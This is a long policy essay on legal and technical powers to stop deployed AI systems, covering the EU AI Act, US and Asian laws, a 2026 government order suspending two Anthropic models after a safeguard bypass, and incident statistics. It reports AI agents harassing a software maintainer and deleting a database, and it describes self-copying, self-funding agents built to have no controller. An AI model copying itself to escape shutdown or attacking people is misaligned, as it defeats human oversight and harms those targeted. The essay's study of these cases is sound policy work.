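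Perez observes that Article 25(4) does not specify what these companies owe one another when someone has to stop the system. An integrator can argue that disabling a faulty system is one of its duties under the Act, so the agreement must cover any help it needs to do that. This argument seems right, but the integrator would be unwise to test it for the first time during an emergency. It could have the developer agree beforehand to answer an emergency line at weekends, suspend a single customer's agent within a fixed time and preserve the logs. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for some of these contracts, and could include such a clause.

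### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

Separate rules cover companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the one behind the hiring agent. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become the provider of a new model.

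The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give an indicative test. A company becomes a model provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computing training the original used, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for others.

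Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than this. Suppose the integrator trains a model with 100 billion parameters on ten million tokens of past hiring decisions. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. A third of 10<sup>25</sup> is more than 500,000 times as much.

Teichmann still calls the threshold one of the Act's most significant grey areas, but cites a 2024 commentary that predates the guidelines. The amount of computing is still a questionable measure, because light training on harmless data weakened many models' refusals in tests by Cao and colleagues. A company can therefore make a model noticeably less safe without becoming its provider.

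An integrator that builds a model into a product for screening CVs is the provider of a high-risk system even if it does no fine-tuning, so the computing test also does not affect who counts as the provider of the hiring agent. Crossing the threshold would add duties to document the integrator's changes to the model, but no duty to build a stop button.

### Whether the Act fits agents

Legal scholars disagree about whether a law written before AI agents became widespread can govern them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act suits conventional AI better because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. The paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, Claude lost more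 than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The failure came from a long series of decisions rather than one bad output, which makes it harder to say when an overseer should have stopped it.

Nannini and colleagues answer that the Act already covers agents. It applies to AI systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that can affect "physical or virtual environments", and lawmakers deliberately avoided naming particular designs. An agent's legal treatment depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to begin by listing every external action, data flow, connected system and affected person. The list would also be a good start on a shutdown plan, because it shows which connections someone would have to cut.

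The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents are AI systems under the Act. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If they are right, the Act does apply to such an agent and keeps it off the market for high-risk uses.

Nannini and colleagues are right that Article 14's requirement on stopping can apply to an agent as easily as to any other software. The criticism by Gardhouse and colleagues is more convincing on the division of duties, since a hiring agent may depend on a model, a program, an email service and a calendar from four different companies. The Omnibus did little to settle the argument. It lists "Agentic AI" among the technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk products, but leaves the stop-button wording unchanged.

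### Seven binding stop requirements among forty instruments

The AI Act is unusual in having a binding stop requirement. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found such requirements in only seven: the EU's Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. Perez counted any binding power to order a halt, any duty to carry one out and any requirement to make one possible.

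The EU's Act, one of the Korean acts and Vietnam's law cover systems in operation, while the others cover a service or someone's use of it. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. One of the Chinese measures, on chatbots that imitate human companions, requires a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records.

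Seven in forty is a low share partly because the forty include voluntary standards and companies' own policies, which couldn't contain a binding legal duty. They also include thirteen similar American statutes on companion chatbots, and counting those as one would make it seven in twenty-eight. Either way, few lawmakers have required a stop, even where the danger is obvious. The chatbot statutes require operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires them to end the conversation. California's failed PAUSE Act would have stopped the chatbot from replying after a second sign of crisis within 72 hours, until one of the operator's staff or agents had reviewed the exchange.

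### When a company decides whether its own duty applies

Many stop duties begin only when the company concludes that something is wrong. Perez calls this the "self-judging trigger". Under the AI Act, the deployer monitors the system using the provider's instructions. The recruitment firm might see that foreign graduates are doing badly, but it has no independent way to find a fault that the instructions don't cover. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models has a similar weakness. Developers that sign it promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose systemic risks aren't acceptable, but they decide what is acceptable.

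The company also has reasons to decide that nothing is wrong. If the recruitment firm suspends the agent under Article 26, it must report the problem to the authority, and its staff must read every CV by hand. An integrator that disables its product stops serving all its customers at once.

The Act's wording limits this discretion. A company must act when it has "reason to consider" that there is a problem, so an authority can later argue that the company had the evidence. That may make companies more careful, but the argument comes after the applicants have been rejected.

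Taking the decision away from companies also has a drawback, because they usually hear about a fault before any regulator does. Perez found only two risk-based triggers that don't depend on the company's own judgement, one in Korea and one in Vietnam, and both rely on a public authority. A provider could make deployers' decisions less subjective by writing a threshold into the instructions for use, such as the share of overturned rejections at which they should suspend the agent.

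### Licences, incident reports and a vetoed shutdown duty in the United States

American states have mostly required companies to report or disclose problems rather than stop a system. Perez covers the main examples, which come from California and New York.

| Law | Status | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Transparency Act (SB 942), California | In operation since 2 August 2026 | A licensee has altered a generative system so that it can't include a required disclosure about the origin of its content | Revoke the licence within 96 hours |
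| SB 53, California | In force | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | Report it within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, New York | Amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | Report it within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
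| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Conditions that the developer would have set in advance | Maintain the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly |

SB 942 is the only one of these that requires anyone to stop using a system. The 96 hours run from when the provider learns of the change, weekends included. The licensee must itself stop using the system once it loses the licence, and public lawyers can sue to enforce the rule. But the rule only concerns labelling, so a licensee could use a system to defraud people and keep its licence under this rule, as long as the system could still label its output. Revoking a licence also doesn't disable a copy on the licensee's own machines, as with open weights.

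SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover much more serious events. Their definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That is a more precise trigger than the AI Act's "reason to consider", but the developer only has to report the incident, either to California's Office of Emergency Services or to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Neither law requires the developer to interrupt the model or specifies what officials should do with the report, so the state would know about the danger without necessarily having the authority or the means to stop it.

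SB 1047 would have gone furthest, by requiring developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown of a model's training, the model itself and every derivative "controlled by" the developer. This would have included a version that a customer had fine-tuned on the developer's servers, but not one that someone had downloaded and altered on their own hardware.

This limit matched the duty to what the developer could actually control, which Article 25 of the AI Act doesn't always do. It left out the copies that are hardest to stop, but a duty to shut those down would have effectively banned open weights, since no developer could have complied. SB 1047 would have partly addressed this gap by requiring operators of large computing clusters to keep a shutdown capability in certain circumstances. That might have made it possible to stop a copy running in a rented data centre, but not one on a private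 machine.

The bill would also have required a developer to consider, before carrying out a shutdown, whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that takes into account the harm a shutdown can cause.

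## Stops ordered by governments

A government can order an AI company to stop a model even if no contract or product law requires it. The US did this in June 2026, when an order aimed at foreign nationals led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for everyone. Officials used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known use of those rules against a particular frontier model.

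### How an order about foreigners stopped everyone

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart, to selected cyber-defenders. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report.

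At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's staff. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

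Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order exempted Americans abroad but barred foreign nationals even if they lived in the United States, such as a French engineer in Boston. When people used Fable through another company's product, Anthropic dealt only with the integrator, so it would have needed every business using the product to check its employees' nationality.

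The government has never published the order, and nearly everything known about its reasons comes from Anthropic, which objected to it. The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood the concern to be the bypass, and says officials gave only verbal evidence of it. Perez adds that the government hasn't stated the order's legal basis. An executive order on advanced AI, signed earlier that month, didn't provide one, and it expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

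Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass shouldn't be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that this standard would prevent any developer from releasing a model, because nobody knows how to make one that can't be jailbroken. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

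If those results are right, the order removed very little danger, since an attacker could have used another model the same evening. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, after the order, when it had a commercial interest in getting the model back on sale. On 12 June, officials knew that someone had got past the safeguards within three days of release and that the model was, by Anthropic's own account, better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A pause of a few days to check whether the bypass went any further would be easy to defend, but it is much harder to justify nearly three weeks without published reasons.

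The government restored access in stages, approving Mythos for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, so the order still affected users after it was lifted.

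### What happened to integrators and their agents

Many of the companies that lost access to Fable had never dealt with Anthropic directly. Outlook Respawn's *Claude Fable 5 Brings Mythos AI to Public Users* lists Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft Foundry and coding tools such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor among the places that offered it at launch. Cloud customers also waited longer to get it back. When Anthropic announced that Fable would return on 1 July, it promised to restore the model on the three cloud platforms "as quickly as possible" but gave no date.

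devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, a post on a small developer site, reports that programs calling Fable got a 404 error, the code for something that doesn't exist, while older Claude models kept working. An integrator without a substitute ready was left much as if Anthropic had suspended its account, with a running program but no model.

Suppose the integrator of the refund agent had moved to Fable on the Wednesday. The letter arrived at 10:21 on Friday night in Britain, so the agent would have stopped that night with its queue unfinished. Staff could sort out the remaining refunds on Saturday morning, but a sudden stop would be more serious for an agent halfway through moving a company's database.

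Greenberg Traurig's advice shows that it was hard for customers to know whether the order affected them. Some products adopt the newest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable without choosing to. The firm told customers to check model names, aliases and fallback settings, and to find out whether a supplier might still be routing requests to a suspended model. It also warned about "deemed exports". Under US rules, letting a foreign colleague use controlled technology can count as exporting it, even if the technology never leaves the country. A company could therefore have to restrict its own agent if foreign staff used it.

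### Stop powers in the EU, Korea, Vietnam and China

Export controls weren't designed for stopping a faulty AI system. Several other governments have powers that are closer to that purpose.

| Law | Who may order a stop | Trigger | What it stops | Who must carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 79 to 83 | A national market surveillance authority | The system presents a risk and breaks the rules, or is high-risk and dangerous despite obeying them | An AI system | The provider or another company responsible for the system |
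| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | Where "necessary and appropriate", for instance after an evaluation finds a serious systemic risk | A general-purpose model | The model's provider |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of a central government agency or a local government | Urgent danger to someone's life or body | A technology or a service that uses it | Whoever develops or uses the technology, or provides the service |
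| Vietnam's AI law | The competent state authority | A serious incident, if the authority thinks a stop necessary | An AI system | The system's developer or provider |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | The regulators responsible for the service | The provider breaks the rules and won't correct the problem, or the breach is serious | A service offered to the public | The service's provider |

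The EU's procedure is the most detailed. Suppose that in 2028, Ireland's authority hears about the hiring agent that rejects applicants with foreign degrees. The authority evaluates the agent under Article 79 and, if it finds a breach, orders the integrator to correct, withdraw or recall the agent within 15 working days at most. The integrator must do so across the whole EU. If it doesn't, the authority can ban the agent in Ireland and notify the other member states. If neither another country nor the Commission objects within three months, the ban stands and the other countries must restrict the agent too. If either objects, Article 81 gives the Commission up to six months from the notification to decide, or 60 days if the case involves a practice the Act prohibits outright.

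Article 80 covers an integrator that has wrongly declared its agent not to be high-risk. Article 82 lets the authority act against a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous, which goes further than the company's own duty to withdraw a faulty system. Article 83 covers formal faults, such as a missing safety mark, and even one of these can lead to withdrawal if the company ignores it.

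The authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before issuing an order. This is fair to the company, but the hiring agent can keep rejecting applicants in the meantime. In urgent cases, the authority can skip this step, and the EU's general rules on product checks also let it ban or recall a product that presents a serious risk. The hiring agent's case might not qualify as urgent, since nobody is in physical danger and each rejected applicant loses only one job opportunity.

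Article 93 is the closest European equivalent of the June order, because it lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a whole model. Although the Act calls this a request, a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first hold talks with the developer and accept binding promises in place of a withdrawal. A request under Article 93 would be easier to comply with than the American order, since it concerns the EU market and a developer can block users by region far more easily than by nationality.

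Korea's law dates from 2020, before chatbots became widely used, and lets more officials request a stop than any of the other laws do. A mayor, for example, could ask a company to stop a delivery robot that was running into pedestrians. The company must comply unless it has a good reason not to, so a dispute would probably be about what counts as a good reason. The law applies only when someone's life or body is in danger, which excludes most of what office agents do, including wrong refunds and unfair rejections.

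Vietnam's authority has more discretion, because it can require a suspension, a recall or a new assessment. But it can do so only after a serious incident, while Korea's officials can act to prevent one.

In China, regulators can suspend a service for breaking any of the rules on generative AI, including the political ones. A provider must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that calls for overturning the socialist system. Regulators could use the same power to suspend a chatbot that leaks medical records or one that answers questions about Tiananmen Square. The national internet regulator can have other organisations block a foreign service that breaks the rules, so it doesn't need the developer's cooperation.

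Perez criticises existing stop laws for neglecting how a system should start again. The June order was better in this one respect, because access returned in stages and only after Anthropic had a fix to show. But nobody had published the conditions in advance, so customers couldn't plan for the return.

### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no general law specifying who may halt a deployed AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bipartisan bill, would require large developers to maintain several separate ways to stop a model, but it covers only the technical means. If Anthropic had already had several such ways, it might have complied with the June order less drastically, but only if one of them could distinguish users by nationality.

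Anthropic's draft bill mainly sets out when the government could block a model's release or use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the terms that Politico published in October. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. A judge in Washington, D.C., would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

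Much of the evidence would come from independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and check developers and their models periodically. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to report it. That is a long time for an imminent risk, and the assessment and the court would each take additional time.

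On Anthropic's account of the facts, the draft would have prevented the June order, because a bypass that gave attackers nothing new couldn't have met the threshold. The company had said in June that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A court hearing would meet most of that description. But officials with a well-founded fear of a disaster that wasn't yet imminent couldn't use this power at all.

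Safety advocates made that objection. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill already before Congress, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim also argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. The June order supports this, if only because it took effect within hours and no judge had to approve it. Unless Anthropic's draft also limits the use of export controls, a future government could ignore the new procedure and send another letter.

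Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of the bill. The company had called the wording that would override some state laws "not precise enough". A separate complaint concerned the court threshold.

None of the three proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in mid-September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse unless sponsors introduce it again in the next one.

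### Why Britain rejected a kill switch

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a broader power during the summer. His amendment to a cyber-security bill would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in "an AI security or operational emergency". Computer Weekly reported that eleven MPs supported it. Members of the House of Lords wanted a similar power.

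The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI on 11 September. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking models in the UK wouldn't prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about AI than the Cabinet Office seems to be, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect people in Britain from systems built in America.

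If criminals abroad use an American model to attack a British hospital, shutting off that model in Britain leaves the attackers with it and might take it from the people defending the hospital. This argument doesn't apply to a faulty system running in a British data centre, which a British order could stop. Hall cites Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, who thinks a worldwide shutdown would be almost impossible. He thinks local shutdowns, which he says are done by unplugging a cable, could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

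Sobel's amendment has a different weakness, because an order to shut down a data centre over a rogue agent might also take down unrelated customers' services, such as a bank's website and the refund shop's checkout. The option to stop only the AI system is much better, provided the data centre's operator can tell which programs belong to it. The term "operational emergency" is also vague for a power this large.

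The government's position was less settled than its answer suggests. A week earlier, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) had reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. In October, the government added its own clause to the cyber bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece hostile to the clause, Smith (2026) says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models and penalise those that refuse. Smith also complains that Parliament would have about a day to examine it. These powers are mainly for gathering information, which a government needs before it can use a stop well.

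The June order had already cut the UK off from both models without warning, as NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article from a law firm, points out. The British government had no say in this American decision, which took a product away from British companies, and refusing to build its own switch did not change that. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the view that British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology.

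### Error, disruption and political abuse

The best argument for letting governments order stops is that companies may not stop their own systems. Vermeer told Hall that a company has incentives not to press a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown costs it money and helps its competitors. The people an AI system harms may not be its customers, so they can't punish the company by leaving, but a government can order a stop on their behalf. It can also order several developers to stop at once, so that none of them has to fear losing business to one that carries on.

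However, officials know less about a model than its developer does, and the June case suggests how they might go wrong. They had a report that a technique worked, but they may not have known the most important fact, which was whether it let an attacker do anything new. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a bypass on four points: how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. A shared scale would help officials judge a bypass better than a single demonstration does. But Anthropic is drafting this one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and all four would benefit from a scale on which few problems justify a recall.

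A mistaken stop can also reduce safety. The order cut off organisations that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. In a more automatic design that Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall, every data-centre chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. This would work even if nobody could reach the rogue program. But a fault in the messaging system, or an attack on it, would stop every hospital, bank and shop that relied on those chips.

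Abuse is the hardest risk to rule out, because an order issued for political reasons can look the same as one issued for safety. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter three months after the Pentagon had blacklisted the company, and a federal judge later found that the blacklisting was unlawful punishment for public criticism. There is no evidence that the June order had the same motive, and the government lifted it within three weeks, which makes that motive somewhat less likely. But outsiders cannot check, because the government published neither its evidence nor its legal basis.

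These risks are a good reason to limit a public stop power, but not to eliminate it. Neither the June order nor Anthropic's draft gets the timing right. The order took effect immediately, before anyone outside the government had reviewed it, while the draft would make officials prove their case before anything stopped. An order could instead take effect at once and lapse after a few days unless a judge renewed it, with the reasons published as far as security allowed. A mistaken stop would then last days rather than weeks, and a government acting in bad faith would soon have to defend itself in court.

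A judge couldn't have narrowed the June stop, though. To bar only foreigners, Anthropic would have needed proof of nationality from every user beforehand, including people who used Fable through other companies' products. Most users would probably have preferred losing the model for three weeks to providing that proof.

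## How often harmful AI is stopped, and where no one can stop it

The June order took two models offline within hours, but most AI systems that cause harm keep running. Perez studied 1,213 reported incidents and found that nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or 80%.

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit. Its May 2026 edition held 1,480 incidents, going back to 2003. Perez used 80 to develop the method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently of each other. The study then left out 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. For the rest, the models recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Where they disagreed, Perez either decided the case personally or applied rules fixed in advance.

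### What stopped the other 241

Companies and other private organisations made 76 of the 241 stops. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, within a day of its first racist messages. Regulators and other government bodies ordered 58, including the 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. Courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34. The remaining 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system, which is probably what most people mean by a "kill switch".

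Some of these stops came after the worst of the harm, so they were not effective vetoes. Perez's rules exclude a withdrawal that follows a completed harm, but this rule is hard to apply. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian, but not a Californian shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots in 2016, within days of one colliding with a small child. The share of harmful systems that someone stopped in time is therefore probably below 20%.

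### What was missing when nothing stopped the system

In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, someone had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but no one had one available. Perez attributes 506 of these to a missing legal or institutional power and 126 to missing technology. No incident was classed as impossible to stop even in principle, but a stop counted as possible if someone could have built the technology for it.

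When a power to stop an AI system was missing, the company running the system usually had the right to switch it off, but nobody had the authority to make the company do so.

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Power missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| **By the system's autonomy** | | |
| Tools that don't act as agents | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
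| Agents | 5 | 30 |
| **By type of harm** | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

The pattern reverses for agents, where technology was missing in 30 cases and a legal power in only five. Perez also counts self-driving vehicles and robots as agents. They account for 23 of the 30 cases and software agents for only six, so the figure is weak evidence that office agents lack an off switch. A self-driving car may lack a sensor that detects a hazard in time to brake, whereas the means to revoke the refund agent's payment key already exist.

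Agents were also stopped more often than tools that don't act as agents, in 32% of their 120 incidents compared with 18%. Perez's figures imply that nobody stopped the agent in the other 82 incidents, though in 47 of those, more than half, somebody had a way to stop it.

People in other fields also leave stops unused. Perez cites aviation research showing that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, though the rules require them to. Reminding people that they can stop a machine may help. After the escalator death near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to press the emergency button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

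### How far to trust the figures

The rate of stops is low partly because the database contains only reported incidents, and people rarely report a system that someone quietly stopped before it did any damage. Only two incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, but this is weak evidence about how current agents behave, because half the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, before most of today's agents existed.

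The models gave the same answer on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.46 and 0.32, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, although this measure tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the answer in five.

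The main finding holds up fairly well despite this. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically throughout, 83% had no stop. The 80% figure counts doubtful cases as having a stop, and it would rise to about 86% if they were counted as having none.

The split between missing legal powers and missing technology is much less reliable, largely because of deepfakes. Perez's rules automatically classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, on the grounds that the main thing missing is a duty to remove it. This rule decided 78 of the 506 legal cases, after the models had disagreed on them. Reclassifying those 78 as technical would cut the legal share from 80% to 68%.

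That test may be too weak, because the models also applied the rule when they agreed, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 were counted as technical gaps, the legal share would fall to 41%. That assumption is extreme, since a platform can delete a deepfake once someone reports it. But nobody can reliably screen out such content beforehand, so a reader who cares most about prevention could reasonably call many of these gaps technical. Perez acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this classification.

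### Which condition was missing

An effective veto also requires knowledge and time, which Perez's two categories don't separate out. A faster switch doesn't help someone who doesn't know anything is wrong.

COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, comes closest to a case of *means without authority*. American courts used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions for years and could have stopped without any new technology. Researchers and litigants documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, but no institution had the job of reviewing, suspending or withdrawing it. But Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge in 2016 and allowed the scores with some cautions, so at least one body seems to have had the authority to stop their use and decided not to.

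A police officer in San Francisco had *authority without means* in 2022, when a Cruise robotaxi drove away after being pulled over. The law let the officer stop the car, but it had no driver to follow the officer's orders. Perez attributes the stop to a technical cutoff in the car's own system. A developer that ends the licence for downloaded weights is in a similar position, with the legal right to stop their use but no technical means to do so.

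*Means and authority without knowledge* is harder to recognise, because the party that could act may never learn that it should. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the code. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent then searched Shambaugh's past work and published an article accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness.

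The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports the operator's explanation that the agent had switched between models from several companies, so none of them could see everything it did. Each company could have cut off its own model but had little reason to. Shambaugh knew what was wrong but didn't know whom to ask to stop it, much like Hugging Face when it couldn't identify the agents attacking it. The operator left the agent running for six days after the article appeared and hasn't explained why. If the operator had read the article, this was also a case in which someone knew of the harm and could have stopped the agent but didn't.

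PocketOS is an example of *all three but no time*. Its founder was able and entitled to revoke the agent's token, but the deletion took nine seconds and was over before he knew about it. Perez's coding has no separate category for such cases. One coder might count this one as missing technology, because nothing delayed the deletion, and another might count it as an available stop that nobody used.

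### Agents whose owners have moved on

MJ Rathbun turned out to have an operator, but outsiders can't tell an agent whose owner stays silent from one that has no owner. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes an agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running even after the person who gave it has moved on, because the agent starts up on a schedule or trigger and acts on whatever it finds.

Suppose a manager at the shop sets up an agent to reorder stock every Monday, then leaves for another job. The agent keeps ordering last year's bestsellers, and nobody notices its cost within a larger cloud bill. The shop could stop it in a minute, but nobody there remembers it exists. Most abandoned agents probably keep running because the people who could stop them don't know about them.

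There is little good evidence of how common abandoned agents are. *Who Can Say No?* cites a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents, while only a fifth had a set way to retire agents they no longer needed. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, and the paper treats the figures as rough. Unapproved agents also aren't necessarily abandoned, since employees may use them every day.

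*ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports that about 500,000 copies of OpenClaw were reachable from the internet in late March. The reports don't show how many still had an owner who was paying attention. More than 15,000 copies were open to a known kind of attack that lets an outsider run commands on the machine. If the owner has stopped paying attention, nobody will install the fix, and an unauthorized outsider may take control of the agent.

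Many abandoned agents will eventually stop without anyone intervening, because a payment card expires, a key lapses or a developer retires the model. A host could stop one sooner, but it would need a way to tell an abandoned agent from a quiet one, and the authority to act. Perez quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who warns that without rules on "under what authority to turn them off", agents could end up like space junk.

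*Who Can Say No?* proposes giving every agent a named owner and an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. This would stop the reordering agent even if everyone had forgotten it. It would also stop some agents that the business still needs, because their owners forgot to renew them.

### Agents designed to have no controller

Some developers have tried to build agents that need no owner. Such an agent keeps its money in a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with the secret key can use without a bank. Its transactions go on a public blockchain, a ledger that thousands of independent computers maintain, so no single company can easily reverse them. The agent can keep the key from its creator by generating it inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. If the agent earns enough, it can pay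 for its own model and servers.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, divide the path to this kind of independence into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's money and accounts | The sponsor, by ending the program or revoking its credentials |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | The host, by shutting down its server |
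| 3 | Rent new servers and copy itself onto them | Hosts acting together, if they remove copies faster than the agent makes them |
| 4 | Change its own code and methods when something blocks it | No single organisation |

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue covers the cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Level 3 depends on how fast the agent copies itself compared with how fast hosts remove the copies. If an agent has 100 copies and adds ten a day while hosts remove twelve, the last copy disappears after 50 days. If hosts remove only nine a day, the number keeps growing. One host can therefore remove every copy on its own servers and still not stop the agent.

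The best-documented attempt at Level 2 fell well short. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that had to earn their running costs online from late March. They had a starting balance of $600, which ran out before any of them earned enough to continue. From 9 May, the researchers kept them running with $15 a day. In mid-June, one agent sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5, which was the group's first independent income and enough for eight hours at that rate.

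The agents struggled partly because websites require phone numbers and tests to prove that visitors are human. Newer models may earn more than those in the experiment, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents also devised an "Escape Pod" protocol, under which the group would confirm that one agent's host had stopped working before an encrypted copy could move elsewhere. The researchers could still halt any of the agents, and they saw no attempt to get around that control.

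Spore.fun, launched in 2024, comes closer to having agents without a controller. Its agents held their own wallets and raised money by issuing cryptocurrency tokens. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent could produce two "children" when its token's value reached a threshold, and it "died" if the value fell too low. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) says no human could intervene to stop these agents.

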